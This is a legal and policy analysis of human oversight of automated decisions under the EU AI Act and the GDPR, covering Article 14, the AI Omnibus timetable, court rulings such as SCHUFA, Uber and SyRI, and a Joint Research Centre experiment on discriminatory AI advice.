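The last condition is the easiest to abuse. The hotel's provider could argue that its tool only prepares the recruiters' work because it hires nobody, even though the recruiters never see 330 of the 400 files and the preparation therefore decides the outcome for those applicants. The Act blocks this argument by treating any listed system that profiles people as high-risk. Scoring someone's suitability for a job is profiling. So was Amsterdam's scoring of benefit applicants, so a system like Smart Check could not use the exemption either. McCann FitzGerald's *Employment Spotlight* tells employers to expect "limited relief" from the exemption.

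The provider decides for itself whether its system qualifies for an exemption. It must document its reasoning before it puts the system on the market, register the system in an EU database, and show the documents to an authority on request. If the provider is wrong and no authority checks its decision, the system may have no overseers, and the people it affects may never find out.

### The five abilities in Article 14

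Article 14 requires the provider to design a high-risk system so that people can effectively oversee it while it is in use. Oversight must aim to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including risks from foreseeable misuse. The provider can build measures into the system, such as a screen that shows why an applicant received a particular score. It can also specify measures for the deployer to carry out, such as checking a sample of refusals. The measures must suit the system's risks, autonomy and context of use.

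Paragraph 4 lists five things that the system, as delivered, must enable overseers to do:

1. *Understand the system's capacities and limits, and monitor it for faults.* A recruiter would need to know, for example, that the tool had learned mostly from people with unbroken careers.
2. *Remain aware of automation bias.* The Act mentions this especially for systems that give information or recommendations to human decision-makers.
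3. *Interpret the output correctly.* A score of 68 could be a probability, a rank or neither, and the difference between 68 and 75 may mean very little.
4. *Decide not to use the system in a particular situation, or disregard, override or reverse its output.*
5. *Intervene in its operation, or stop it safely with a button or similar procedure.*

The power to override comes closest to what the GDPR means by human intervention, and the hotel's tool may well not provide it. Recruiters cannot override a score they never see, so the provider would have to let them open the files below the cut-off. A stop button matters most for machines that move or act by themselves, but stopping a screening tool helps applicants only if somebody then reads the applications.

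The requirement on automation bias is rather modest. Providers must enable overseers to stay aware of the tendency to rely too much on a system's output, but they do not have to show that this awareness makes overseers follow bad advice less often. The words "as appropriate and proportionate" also qualify everything on the list of what overseers must be able to do. Providers only have to make these things possible, so whether a recruiter ever reverses a score depends largely on the employer.

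### What the deployer must arrange

Article 26 requires the deployer to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". Together with Article 14, which deals with information, it covers much of the five-part test for meaningful participation. Neither article mentions time. "Necessary support" could include it, and a regulator ought to read it that way, but Article 26 also leaves the deployer free to organise its own resources. The two articles also don't expressly require anyone to measure whether the overseers improve results.

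The Act does not generally require a person to review every case. The hotel chain would need 33 hours to read all 330 rejected applications at six minutes each. Checking one in ten would take just over three hours, and the Act may well permit this, but the woman would then have only a one-in-ten chance of a recruiter reading her file. If the provider's instructions require a review of every refusal, the deployer must follow them. However, a provider that sells its tool as a way to save time has little reason to include that requirement.

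Deployers have other duties that make oversight easier to carry out and to check. They must monitor the system and keep any logs they control for at least six months. The logs might contain evidence, for example, that recruiters had accepted all of the last 5,000 scores. A deployer that has reason to think the system endangers health, safety or fundamental rights must suspend its use and inform the provider and the authorities. Public authorities may not use a high-risk system that is missing from the EU database.

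The rules are strictest for remote biometric identification, which recognises people at a distance, for instance by comparing faces in camera footage with a database. Under Article 14(5), the deployer may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified it. Separate checks matter because a second checker who knows the first one's answer may just agree with it.

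EU or national law can lift this requirement for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum if the legislature considers it disproportionate. A false match can do the most damage in those fields, so the exceptions may remove much of the rule's value. A weaker safeguard remains for identification from recorded footage. Police may not base a decision with an adverse legal effect solely on the system's output. One officer's confirmation might be enough to satisfy this ban, which raises the same question about token involvement as Article 22. To use such a system in a targeted search for a suspect or convicted person, police also need authorisation from a court or similar authority within 48 hours at the latest, except when they are first identifying a suspect from objective facts.

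### What the rejected applicant can demand

Under Article 26(11), the hotel chain must inform the woman that she is subject to a high-risk system that makes or helps make decisions about people. The duty also covers partly automated decisions, so the chain cannot avoid it by involving a recruiter. The provision does not specify when the chain must tell her, and a sentence on the application form might be enough. It also does not require the chain to volunteer her score.

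Article 86 lets her ask for an explanation if the decision rests on the output of a high-risk system listed in Annex III and affects her legally or in a similarly significant way. She must also consider that it harms her health, safety or fundamental rights. Losing a job opportunity should qualify. The chain must then clearly explain the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. That should mean telling her that recruiters saw only applicants above 75 and that her career gap lowered her score. A general description of the software would not enable her to challenge the decision effectively. The European consumer organisation BEUC argues in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that explanations must enable consumers to do so.

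The right does not apply to systems used in critical infrastructure, and other EU or national laws can restrict it. It also does not apply where another EU law already provides such an explanation. If nobody at the chain considered her application, Article 15 of the GDPR should give her an explanation. If a recruiter considered it and could see the score, her right under the GDPR is uncertain, but Article 86 entitles her to an explanation.

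The explanation may also help her use Article 22 of the GDPR, since the chain can hardly describe the tool's role without revealing whether a recruiter opened her file. If none did, she may be able to demand human intervention. If a recruiter did weigh up her application, she gets only the explanation, because the AI Act gives her no right to have a human reconsider the case, to state her view or to contest the result.

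She can complain under Article 85 to a market surveillance authority, the kind of body that keeps unsafe products off the market. Any person or organisation with grounds to suspect an infringement can complain. The authority takes complaints into account in its supervision, but the article does not entitle her to a ruling on her application. The AI Omnibus has complicated the choice of authority. If the provider built the tool on its own general-purpose AI model, the Commission's AI Office normally supervises the provider, while the national authority still supervises the hotel chain. The AI Office can choose whether to act on a complaint.

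An equality body may be more useful to her, because it can get documentation about the system that she cannot request herself. The amended Article 77 lets public bodies that enforce EU anti-discrimination law obtain this documentation through the market surveillance authority if they need it for their work.

### Effective oversight or human presence

Scholars disagree about whether Article 14 improves on Article 22. Baum and Laux think it may, because an overseer who merely approves the system's outputs does not satisfy it. They also argue that an overseer can correct more than a single result by intervening in the software, the tools its users work with, the users themselves or the organisation around them. At the hotel chain, someone who samples 33 refusals might notice that career gaps lowered several scores, and could then have the tool changed and every affected application reopened.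 A right to human intervention, by contrast, helps only the applicants who use it. This wider reach is the best argument for the AI Act's approach, though it depends on an overseer who notices the pattern and an employer willing to reopen the files.

Baum and Laux think it is risky to give both roles to the same person. A recruiter who uses scores to choose applicants and also watches for errors in those scores is partly checking their own judgement, which the scores may already have shaped. They want organisations to treat this as a design problem. Article 14 does not require the two roles to be held by different people.

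In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) worry more about whether people can do what the law requires. They write that calls for human oversight usually don't specify what it involves, that overseers can miss wrong outputs or add errors of their own, and that some oversight may not be humanly possible. They think the worst outcome is an illusion of control, in which overseers are responsible for preventing harm but have no means to do so. Baum and Laux are among the paper's 20 authors, and the two readings are compatible, since one can think that Article 14 sets a high standard and still doubt that anyone can meet it.

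The Act does not define "effectively". Gaube and colleagues propose judging oversight by whether it makes harm less likely and less severe, and distinguish three levels of ambition. In *handover*, a person takes over when the system fails or reaches the limits of its competence. In *error detection*, the person finds inadequate outputs and decides whether to override them. In *synergy*, the person relies on the system when it is right and intervenes when it is wrong, up to the point where the two together do better than either alone. Handover would not help the rejected woman, because the tool was working as designed. Error detection might, if a recruiter saw that two years of caring have little bearing on her ability to run a reception desk. Until a court or regulator decides how much Article 14 requires, a provider can argue for the least demanding level.

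Bauer, who runs a compliance firm, thinks regulators will struggle to enforce the standard. They cannot tell from a system's output whether a person is able to override it, and Bauer argues that this ability decays when the system works well. Regulators can check that a deployer appointed and trained someone, but that is weak evidence that the person would catch a mistake. Bauer therefore looks to contracts in which a provider promises to pay if both the AI and the human fallback fail. Suppose each failure costs a client €10,000, and the client can prove only half of them. The provider must then promise at least €20,000 per proven failure to cover the client's average loss. If courts enforce no more than the actual loss, they will cut this to €10,000. The promise then no longer covers the average loss and, in Bauer's model, no longer distinguishes providers with real oversight from the rest.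 Bauer calibrated the model but did not estimate it from court decisions. A larger drawback here is that such a contract protects the hotel chain, as the client, and not the applicant.

AI agents, which carry out long series of actions by themselves, make Article 14 harder to apply. In *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) observe that the usual models of oversight depend on identifiable moments at which a person can step in. A hiring agent might search for candidates, write to them, arrange interviews and turn people down. Approving every step would defeat the purpose of using the agent, but reviewing the overall pattern later might be too late to prevent harm. Baum and colleagues suggest that the person in charge should set rules, values and conditions for escalation in advance, inspect the results and then revise the rules, which they argue is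 compatible with Article 14. The hotel chain could, for instance, require its agent to refer every refusal involving a career gap to a recruiter. Advance rules are a sensible addition, but they only cover problems someone has foreseen, and they can give a false impression of control.

As worded, Article 14 sets the higher standard. But it does not give the affected person a right to human review, and compliance with it is harder to verify than whether anyone read a file. Someone who has already been refused may benefit more from even a limited right to human review than from a stricter duty that only a regulator can enforce.

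### Standards and guidance

Harmonised standards could settle part of this dispute. European standards bodies write them at the Commission's request, and a provider that follows them is presumed to comply with the corresponding parts of the Act. For many providers, "effectively" will therefore mean in practice whatever a standard on oversight requires. This matters especially for hiring and credit tools, whose providers assess their own compliance, because biometric systems are currently the only ones in Annex III that may need an outside body's assessment.

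The AI Omnibus (Regulation (EU) 2026/1744) postpones the high-risk duties, citing delays to the standards and the slow creation of national authorities. The Commission should have supporting measures ready "in due time" under the regulation, which sets no general deadline. A useful standard would require testing overseers with planted errors, as the Dutch data protection authority proposes for reviewers under the GDPR.

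Official guidance on oversight is also incomplete. The Commission had until 2 February 2026 to explain which systems are high-risk, but published its draft on 19 May and consulted on it until 23 July. The draft is not binding and leaves compliance with the high-risk duties to separate guidelines. The Omnibus requires those guidelines to cover Articles 8 to 15 and Article 26, but sets no deadline. Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA, has a guideline on Article 14, but following it does not create a presumption of compliance.

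### The new dates

The AI Omnibus entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the high-risk duties for listed uses were due to begin. It did not change the wording of Articles 14, 26, 85 or 86.

| Systems | When the high-risk duties apply |
|---|---|
| Listed uses, such as hiring, credit and benefits | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in regulated products | 2 August 2028 |
| Older systems intended for public authorities | By 2 August 2030, or earlier after a significant design change |
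| Components of large EU databases for borders and policing, if in service before 2 August 2027 | By 31 December 2030 |
| Other older systems | Only after a significant design change |

The last row may matter more than the postponement. If a provider lawfully put one unit of a system on the market before the duties began, recital 39 of the Omnibus allows it to keep selling the same model without meeting them. The hotel chain could buy its screening tool in 2029 and still be outside the high-risk rules, if the model first went on sale in November 2027 and its design has not changed significantly. Providers update software often, which should limit this loophole, but they now have a reason to keep the changes small. Public authorities have a final date for compliance, but private employers and banks do not.

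The Omnibus also weakens the general duty on training. Article 4 used to require providers and deployers to ensure that their staff had a sufficient level of AI literacy. They now have to take measures to support the development of AI literacy, but need not guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level. This is a compromise, since an earlier draft from the Council of the European Union would have moved the duty to the member states and the Commission. Article 26 still contains the stricter requirement that overseers have the necessary training, but it takes effect only when the other high-risk duties do. Until then, the hotel chain must make some effort to educate its recruiters about AI, but need not ensure that any of them can oversee the tool.

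Providers that claim an Article 6(3) exemption must still register their systems, but with less information. The Omnibus removes two entries from the form: the short summary of why the provider considers the system not high-risk, and the list of member states where it is available. The public can still see which of the four conditions the provider relies on, and authorities can request the full assessment. The summary would have helped someone who suspects that a tool presented as preparatory in fact ranks applicants.

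For AI in products, the Commission can also limit Article 14 and other requirements where product law gives equivalent or better protection. It must specify these cases by 2 August 2027. The change does not affect hiring tools, which are high-risk because of their use rather than because they are part of a product.

### What protects people until December 2027

The Omnibus did not postpone Articles 85 and 86, which have applied since 2 August 2026, but it is doubtful whether anyone can yet obtain an explanation under Article 86. The right depends on a system being high-risk, and the rules that classify systems as high-risk do not apply until December 2027. Deployers of older systems have a further argument, because a transitional rule exempts operators of those systems from almost the whole Act until the design changes significantly. A court might reject both arguments because the legislature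 chose to leave Article 86 in force. A job applicant would have to go to court to find out, and Article 26 does not yet require the employer to tell her that it used the tool.

The AI Act's bans on certain practices already apply but do not cover ordinary applicant screening. EU equality law covers recruitment, so an employer may have to justify marking down career breaks if this puts women at a particular disadvantage. A rejected applicant will struggle to show that disadvantage without access to other applicants' results.

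Liability law offers little help to a rejected job applicant. The Commission withdrew its proposed AI Liability Directive in February 2025. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to implement the new Product Liability Directive, which makes it easier to prove that complex software was defective. But it compensates people for injury, damaged property and lost data, not for losing the chance of a job.

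The GDPR is therefore still her main protection. She can request her data, have errors corrected and, if the refusal was solely automated, rely on Article 22. The recruiters did not look at her file and chose the ten receptionists from 70 others.

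## What courts and regulators have decided

To use Article 22 of the GDPR, the rejected hotel applicant would have to persuade a court or a data protection authority that no recruiter really decided her case. Much therefore depends on who interprets the word "solely". Biber concludes that judges are pivotal to ensuring meaningful human participation, because only a case-by-case inquiry can show whether a human step was genuine. The AI Act's duties for high-risk systems do not apply yet, so the rulings that test this claim concern the GDPR, passenger data and general public law.

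### The SCHUFA judgment

In July 2018 a German woman applied to TeamBank for a loan of €5,000. SCHUFA, the country's dominant credit agency, sent the bank a score of 85.96%. The bank classed this as "significantly increased to high risk" and turned her down, although SCHUFA had no record of her missing a payment, according to PPC Land's *German court says SCHUFA must explain why credit scores hurt consumers*. When she asked how SCHUFA had calculated the score, it described its methods in general terms but kept the factors and their weights secret. It also said that the lenders who bought its scores made the actual decisions, which would place the human decision-maker at TeamBank.

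The regional data protection commissioner sided with SCHUFA in 2020. The woman went to the Administrative Court of Wiesbaden, which referred the case to the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU). In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA judgment, the CJEU held that calculating a score can itself be a decision. SCHUFA produced the score automatically. The score also affected the woman significantly because, according to the Wiesbaden court, banks almost always refused a loan when the score was too low.

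The judges were also concerned about a gap in protection. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA would owe the applicant no explanation, and the bank could not give her one because it did not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score. The judges confirmed the data protection authorities' view that Article 22 is a prohibition.

Under this judgment, a court considers how far the outcome depended on the score. Under the authorities' 2018 guidelines, what matters is whether the reviewer had the authority to change the decision and considered all the data. The two tests can give different results. Suppose a bank refuses 97 of every 100 applicants with a low score. Its staff may have signed the refusals without reading the files, or they may have read all 100 files and agreed with the software 97 times. Under the judgment, the score might count as the decision in both cases. An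 applicant may find the judgment's test easier to meet, since statistics could prove that the outcome depended on the score, but the test does not measure whether anyone thought about her application.

### How German courts applied it

The judgment relies on a factual finding about how banks use scores (Verfassungsblog, 2023), so other courts could reach a different finding about another lender. German courts soon did, and PayTechLaw's *The Determining Role of the Schufa Score in Third-Party Decisions* describes the split.

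| German court | What it required | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Leipzig Regional Court, May 2024 | An abstract risk that the score decides | Ban on automated scoring |
| Munich Higher Regional Court, February 2025 | Specific proof that the score determined this decision | Claim failed |
| Bamberg Regional Court, March 2025 | Inference from letters by banks and the score's commercial use | Ban on solely automated scoring of the claimant; €1,000 in damages |
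| Bayreuth Regional Court, April 2025 | Nothing further unless SCHUFA rebuts a presumption | €3,000 in damages for several violations |
| Nuremberg Higher Regional Court, June 2025 | Specific proof, as in Munich | Claim failed |

The Bayreuth court also required SCHUFA to explain how strongly each item of data affected the score. According to the version published in the Bavarian legal database Gesetze Bayern (2025), damages can compensate for the sense of powerlessness that opaque automated processing causes. IamExpat's *Consumers can’t be denied contracts based on auto SCHUFA score, court rules* reports that a man in Bremen whose score had kept him from renting a home or getting insurance won €1,000. SCHUFA announced appeals against the Leipzig, Bamberg and Bayreuth judgments.

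The higher courts justified their caution by pointing to banking law, which obliges lenders to consider income and assets as well as a score. But this duty does not prove that a particular bank did so, and an applicant cannot see the bank's procedures. In an opinion quoted by Biber, the Advocate General, who advises the CJEU, had proposed asking whether the lender relied on the score "in accordance with consistent practice". This wording might have helped, because a court could then have examined how the bank usually treated low scores without requiring the applicant to reconstruct her own refusal. The CJEU left the phrase out of its answer.

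The Wiesbaden court decided the original case in late 2025, more than seven years after the refusal. TeamBank had argued that the score was only one factor among many. The court found that the bank relied on it enough for Article 22 to apply, noting that SCHUFA had made a special scoring model for this type of loan. The bank consulted that model for every application. The judges required SCHUFA to tell the woman which data it had used, rank them by influence, and explain why 85.96% meant a high risk. This information had to be specific to her rather than abstract or general, according to a digest by the regional chamber of commerce IHK Saarland. SCHUFA could keep its formula secret. The commissioner had to take action against SCHUFA but could choose the means. The ruling did not oblige anyone at the bank to reconsider the loan.

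Germany's Federal Court of Justice considered the burden of proof in four SCHUFA cases on 21 October 2026. It set aside the judgments and sent the cases back to Dresden, according to ntv's *Auskunft über Schufa-Score* (2026). Nicolas (2026), in *SCHUFA-Urteil*, writes that the test is whether a company's decision on a contract depends decisively on the score, and presents the ruling as a victory for the data collectors. Hesse (2026), in *SCHUFA vor Gericht*, is more positive, noting that the court improved consumers' position on proof, although SCHUFA need not disclose anything further for now. Schebitz (2026), in *SCHUFA-Auskunft*, also treats what claimants have to show as a central part of the ruling. Nicolas and Hesse may both be right, because claimants still have to connect the score to the refusal but should now find this easier.

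In April 2025 SCHUFA announced a score with 12 published criteria in place of more than 250 possible factors, and it has launched a free account where people can see their data and score, according to the consultancy PwC Legal. The rulings were probably one reason for these changes. The changes help people who never sue, but a bank can follow a simple score just as automatically as a complicated one.

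The effect on banks is harder to predict. PayTechLaw advises lenders that want to stay outside Article 22 to show that they assess each application as a whole, and to document any human involvement and how much weight the score carries. Some banks may respond by considering applicants more carefully, while others will find it cheaper to improve their records.

### The explanation people are owed

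In Austria, a mobile phone operator refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had found her not creditworthy. No employee at either company seems to have considered whether she could afford it. The Austrian data protection authority ordered the agency to explain the assessment, and in October 2019 the Federal Administrative Court found that it had not done so sufficiently. That ruling became final, but the agency added nothing to its explanation, which described the customer's credit standing as very good. The city of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcement, declared that explanation adequate.

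She went back to court, and the judges in Vienna appointed an expert. The expert thought she should receive the mathematical formula, the value the agency had given her for each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. The expert also thought the agency would have to let her check this information by providing a list of the scores it had calculated by the same method in the six months before and after hers.

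In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the CJEU held that a credit agency had to give the woman it had scored a concise and intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to her data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would meet this standard, but it might be enough to tell her how far different data would have changed the result. The loan applicant who scored 412 because of an old debt, for example, might be told that she would have scored 470 without it, so that she would know what to contest.

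The judges linked the explanation to participation because people cannot properly contest a solely automated decision if they do not understand the reasons for it. Participation is a better basis for the right than general transparency, because it gives courts a practical test of whether an explanation is good enough. But a person can understand an explanation without being able to tell whether it is true. The Austrian customer had already received information that did not match her treatment. She can check the data that went into her score, but she may need an authority or a court to check the calculation.

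Under the judgment, a company that considers some of the information a trade secret must hand it to the supervisory authority or court, which weighs the interests involved and decides how much the person may see. National law cannot exclude access as a general rule whenever a trade secret is involved, which is what Austrian law did. The CJEU emphasises in its press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), that the person must be able to understand and challenge the decision.

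This arrangement needs authorities that can assess the material. In *Ensuring Justice and Non-Discrimination in Automated Decision-Making*, Popescu Ljungholm (2026) argues that authorities lack the technical training and resources to verify complex algorithms, and the Vienna court did need an outside expert. The CJEU ruled more than five years after the customer won her case against the agency.

### Human review of airline passengers

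The PNR Directive requires staff to review every automated match in airline booking data. The CJEU set out how staff must do this in *Ligue des droits humains* (2022). Belgium's Constitutional Court had referred the case after the Belgian human rights organisation of that name challenged the national law implementing the directive.

The judges upheld the directive but interpreted it strictly. They cited European Commission figures for 2018 and 2019, in which reviewers had found at least five in every six people flagged by the software to be false matches. Few other cases provide such clear evidence that human intervention changes results, since reviewers who merely confirmed the software's output could not have produced these figures. The figures do not show whether the reviewers were right about the remaining matches.

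The high error rate was also a reason to regulate the review. Member states must give reviewers clear and precise rules, and objective criteria for checking whether a match points to someone who may be involved in terrorism or serious crime and whether the automated processing discriminates. Reviewers must document their work so that others can check its lawfulness. Where appropriate, the authorities that receive a match must prefer the reviewer's conclusion to the software's. These conditions cover competence, information and authority more concretely than Article 22 does, but they set no minimum time for each review.

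The judges also concluded that the directive rules out self-learning systems that can change the risk criteria or their weights without human review, because it requires the criteria to be set in advance. It might be impossible to find out why such a system had flagged a passenger, who would then have no effective way to challenge the result. In court, passengers must be able to examine the criteria and how the programs work, except where state security is at stake.

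In October 2023 the Belgian Constitutional Court annulled parts of the national law. An organisation was able to challenge the law itself, so the case did not depend on a passenger finding out about a match.

### Uber's reviewers in Kraków

Uber blocked several drivers from its app for alleged fraud. Software looked for suspicious patterns, such as repeated cancellations in a short time. According to Uber, members of a specialist risk team in Kraków then examined the cases, and two employees had to agree before the company deactivated an account. In 2021 the Amsterdam District Court accepted this description and concluded that the decisions were not solely automated.

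On 4 April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal came to the opposite conclusion, finding that the limited human intervention was not "much more than a purely symbolic act". According to Biber, the court relied on Uber's own privacy statement, which called the deactivation of users identified as fraudulent an automated decision, and on the messages to drivers, which were very general and did not mention anything specific that they had done. The court also took into account that the risk team worked in Poland. Uber had not shown what qualifications or knowledge its reviewers had.

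The two Amsterdam courts assessed the same human step but disagreed about how much proof it needed. The first accepted that people had been involved, while the second wanted to know what they had contributed. The vague messages were particularly good evidence that the review was inadequate, because a reviewer who had established that a driver had committed fraud should have been able to tell the driver what the fraud was. The team's location is weaker evidence, since a reviewer in Kraków with the whole file and enough time may do better than a hurried one in Amsterdam. Location matters mainly if it prevents the reviewer from talking to the driver.

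In parallel judgments on Uber and Ola, another ride-hailing company, the court also applied Article 22 to ride assignment, price calculation, driver ratings and fraud probability scores. The article therefore covered routine decisions that determine what a driver earns, as well as dismissal. The companies had to give drivers information about these processes and could not refuse simply by citing trade secrecy.

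The drivers found the judgment hard to enforce. In October 2023 the Amsterdam District Court held that Uber had not given two of them the required information and owed €584,000 in penalties. Even after a court finds that a company's human review was only token, the company may therefore spend months disputing what it has to disclose.

### Welfare, teachers and electricity discounts

In disputes with public authorities, judges have often relied on general public law instead of Article 22. SyRI, a Dutch system for detecting welfare fraud, linked data from several government bodies and produced reports on people who seemed worth investigating. Officials were supposed to investigate before anyone lost a benefit. Human rights organisations and activists argued that such a report was already an automated decision.

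In February 2020 the District Court of The Hague found that a SyRI risk report significantly affected a person's private life, even though it had no direct legal effect. The court did not decide whether the report fell under Article 22 of the GDPR, because the SyRI legislation already violated the right to private life in Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights. The legislation disclosed too little about the risk indicators, the risk model and the method of analysis, so people could neither foresee the intrusion nor defend themselves against it. The officials at the end of the process did not remedy this, since an innocent person cleared by a careful investigator would still have been investigated.

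The Dutch government did not appeal, and it abandoned SyRI. This protected everyone the system might have selected, including people who would never have found out about it. But the ruling did not prevent agencies from combining data in other ways. In 2024 the Dutch parliament passed a law, which opponents had nicknamed "Super SyRI", on data sharing between public bodies.

The Italian cases concerned an algorithm that assigned teachers to schools in 2016. It made structural mistakes and sent thousands of teachers to the wrong posts. According to a report by AlgorithmWatch that Biber cites, some teachers with autistic children had to move from Calabria in the south to Prato in Tuscany. In practice, no official assessed each placement.

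In April 2019 the Council of State, Italy's highest administrative court, held that authorities may use algorithms but must make them fully "knowable". Citizens and judges must be able to understand the procedure, the data and the rule that the software applies, though the authority need not explain this in computer code. In September the regional administrative court of Lazio went further and limited software to "a merely auxiliary and instrumental role", reasoning that it could never fully replace an official's investigation and judgement.

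The Council of State took a more moderate position that December. It accepted algorithms even for administrative decisions involving discretion, but ruled out decisions made by algorithms alone. The process must include a person who can check, validate or refute the automated result. The judges called this a "human in the loop". Under Baum and Laux's causal definition, however, an official who can only refute a result after the software has produced it is *on* the loop. The Italian rule therefore seems to allow either arrangement, provided the official has real power over the outcome.

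This formula has influenced later law. Italy's 2023 public procurement code requires a human contribution of this kind when authorities use automated procedures for public contracts, and also adopts the principles of knowability and non-discrimination. Bidders in Italy can now rely on a statute for rules that judges developed in disputes over teachers. The formula still does not specify how much time or information an official needs to refute a result.

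In Spain, the dispute was about BOSCO, a program that determines whether people qualify for a discount on their electricity bills. The supplier enters an application, and BOSCO checks the applicant's circumstances against the legal conditions. Civio, a foundation that campaigns for transparency, found that the program was rejecting some eligible people, including some widowed pensioners, and requested its source code in 2018. The authorities refused, citing intellectual property and security, and two lower courts upheld the refusal.

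The Spanish Supreme Court ruled for Civio on 11 September 2025 and granted it access to the code of software that decides on social rights. It held that the public interest in examining such software outweighed the objections in this case. The judgment is important for programs that apply fixed rules, since these normally fall outside the AI Act. Because it rests on the right of access to public information, an organisation can use it without finding an applicant who is willing to sue.

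In the Austrian case, the CJEU did not accept a complex formula as a proper explanation. BOSCO is compatible with that ruling because source code and explanations serve different people. An applicant needs to know that the program left out her pension, whereas an organisation like Civio needs the code to find out how many other pensioners the same error affects. Neither source code nor an explanation provides a human review, but both make it much easier to support a request for one.

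### The Foodinho decisions

Data protection authorities can start investigations themselves, in principle without waiting for someone to suspect an algorithm. The Italian authority, the Garante, inspected the food delivery company Foodinho, part of the Glovo group, and fined it €2.6 million in 2021. Foodinho managed about 19,000 riders through software that scored them and gave higher-scoring riders better access to working hours. The company had not properly informed the riders about the system or ensured its results were accurate.

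Foodinho also had no adequate procedure for riders to obtain human intervention, express their views or contest the decisions. Article 22(3) requires these as minimum safeguards, and it is the law's clearest requirement for a human role. The Garante ordered the company to introduce the safeguards and to check the system for errors and discrimination, including discrimination caused by customer ratings. A few months earlier, the Bologna court had applied equality law to a similar ranking system in its judgment against Deliveroo.

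The second case began after a Foodinho rider died in a road accident in Florence in 2022. The company's system then sent him an automatic message saying that his account had been deactivated for breaking its terms. In November 2024 the Garante fined Foodinho €5 million for violations affecting more than 35,000 riders. It found that riders still did not have effective access to human intervention or a proper way to contest decisions, including those that blocked them from the platform. It also found that the app had collected location data outside working hours, and it banned the use of facial recognition to check riders' identities.

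A second investigation found some of the same problems three years later, which suggests that a fine and an order are not enough unless the authority follows up. But the Garante did follow up, and its orders covered the whole workforce. A court hearing one deactivated rider's case could not easily have done the same.

### How much courts can do

Biber's argument draws on the SyRI, Italian teachers, SCHUFA and Uber disputes. In all four, judges had to work out what an algorithm did before they could apply the law, and they did not simply accept an organisation's description of its own procedure. This supports the claim that interpretation matters. But only the Uber judges examined the work of people who reviewed the software's results. The SyRI judgment did not rule on Article 22, the Italian rulings set principles for a process with almost no reviewers, and the SCHUFA judgment treated the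 decision as made before any bank employee acted. *Ligue des droits humains*, which Biber does not discuss, is better support because it sets out how reviewers should do their work.

The Amsterdam Court of Appeal has applied Article 22 to decisions that received only perfunctory human review. Popescu Ljungholm's claim that even such review removes a decision from the article's scope is therefore too strong as a statement of law. In practice it is often true, because an organisation can treat its decisions as human-made until someone proves otherwise.

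Popescu Ljungholm objects more convincingly that the CJEU's rulings on credit scoring came after the harm, and in cases whose claimants had the resources, knowledge and stamina to sue. The SCHUFA and BOSCO disputes each took about seven years. SCHUFA answers some 320,000 inquiries a day, according to PPC Land, so even a thousand successful lawsuits a year would concern only a tiny share of its scores. Most people also never file a complaint. The SCHUFA claimant knew that her bank had used a score, but someone selected by SyRI might not have known about the selection.

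Rulings can have effects beyond the parties. When the CJEU interprets EU law, its interpretation also binds other national courts facing a similar issue, according to its press release on SCHUFA, *The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) opposes two data processing practices* (2023). The SyRI judgment ended a whole system, and the Italian principles are now in a statute. Rulings have the most effect on others when they concern a law or the design of a system. They have less when they depend on how one bank treated one applicant, because the next applicant has to prove the facts again.

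Litigated cases are also not a representative sample of automated decisions, so they don't establish that most human review is symbolic. People are more likely to sue if the consequences are serious, if a union or campaign group supports them, and if the organisation has left evidence, such as Uber's privacy statement. Both organisations with careful reviewers and those that hide their software well may rarely appear in court. Popescu Ljungholm makes this point about SyRI, a case that is useful because it is unusually well documented, but unrepresentative for the same reason. The cases show that token review exists and that judges can recognise it, but not how common it is.

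Biber is right that courts determine what human participation means in law, but whether an individual benefits often depends on who has to prove what. Uber lost in Amsterdam partly because it could not show what its reviewers contributed, while the claimants in Munich and Nuremberg lost because they could not show how much their scores had counted. The organisation that uses the software has the files, the instructions to staff and the record of overrides, so it makes sense to require it to provide the evidence. When the court in Dresden decides the four SCHUFA cases again, it will become clearer how far German consumers can count on courts to do this.

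## Experiments on people who supervise algorithms

Judges who ask whether a bank employee really considered an application assume that real consideration would have made a difference. EU legislation rests on the same assumption about overseers, who are supposed to notice when software makes a mistake or discriminates, correct the result, and leave correct results alone. Unlike statutes and judgments, experiments can show how often people fail at each of these tasks, because the researchers usually know which results are wrong and can ask some participants to decide without software for comparison.

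### Hiring and lending with fair and discriminatory advice

The experiment most closely connected to EU law comes from the European Commission's own research service, the Joint Research Centre. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, describes its three stages. In the first, 528 members of the public in Italy and Germany played applicants. They added up numbers for five minutes, as a stand-in for doing a job. They also received a small loan, which tripled in value, and chose how much to pay back.

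The researchers then trained software on these results to predict which applicants would do well. A "generic" version used gender and nationality as well as age, education, income and an interview score. A "fair" version left out gender and nationality, which made it somewhat less accurate.

In the summer of 2023, 1,411 professionals from human resources and banking chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs. Of these, 460 worked without software, 474 had advice from the fair version and 477 had advice from the generic one. Their pay depended partly on how well one of their chosen applicants had done.

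The conditions were good for catching discrimination. The researchers told professionals who used the generic version that it took account of gender and nationality, and that relying on it might lead them to discriminate. The screen also showed a grade for each characteristic, so a recruiter might see two plus signs beside "male" and two minus signs beside "female".

The professionals followed the discriminatory advice as often as the fair advice, but they didn't follow either very much. Even when one applicant's overall grade was two levels higher, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. In the lending task, their chosen applicants repaid an average of 107 to 110 units on a loan of 100, with or without advice. Following the software would have brought in 115 units with the fair version and 120 with the generic one.

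But this weak influence was enough to change who was successful. Professionals working alone favoured women and Germans. The generic software strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. With its advice, professionals became biased against women, and Italians did worse too. Knowing that the software discriminated did not lead people to correct it. With the fair software, the bias against men disappeared, but the bias against Italians remained even though nationality had been removed from the software.

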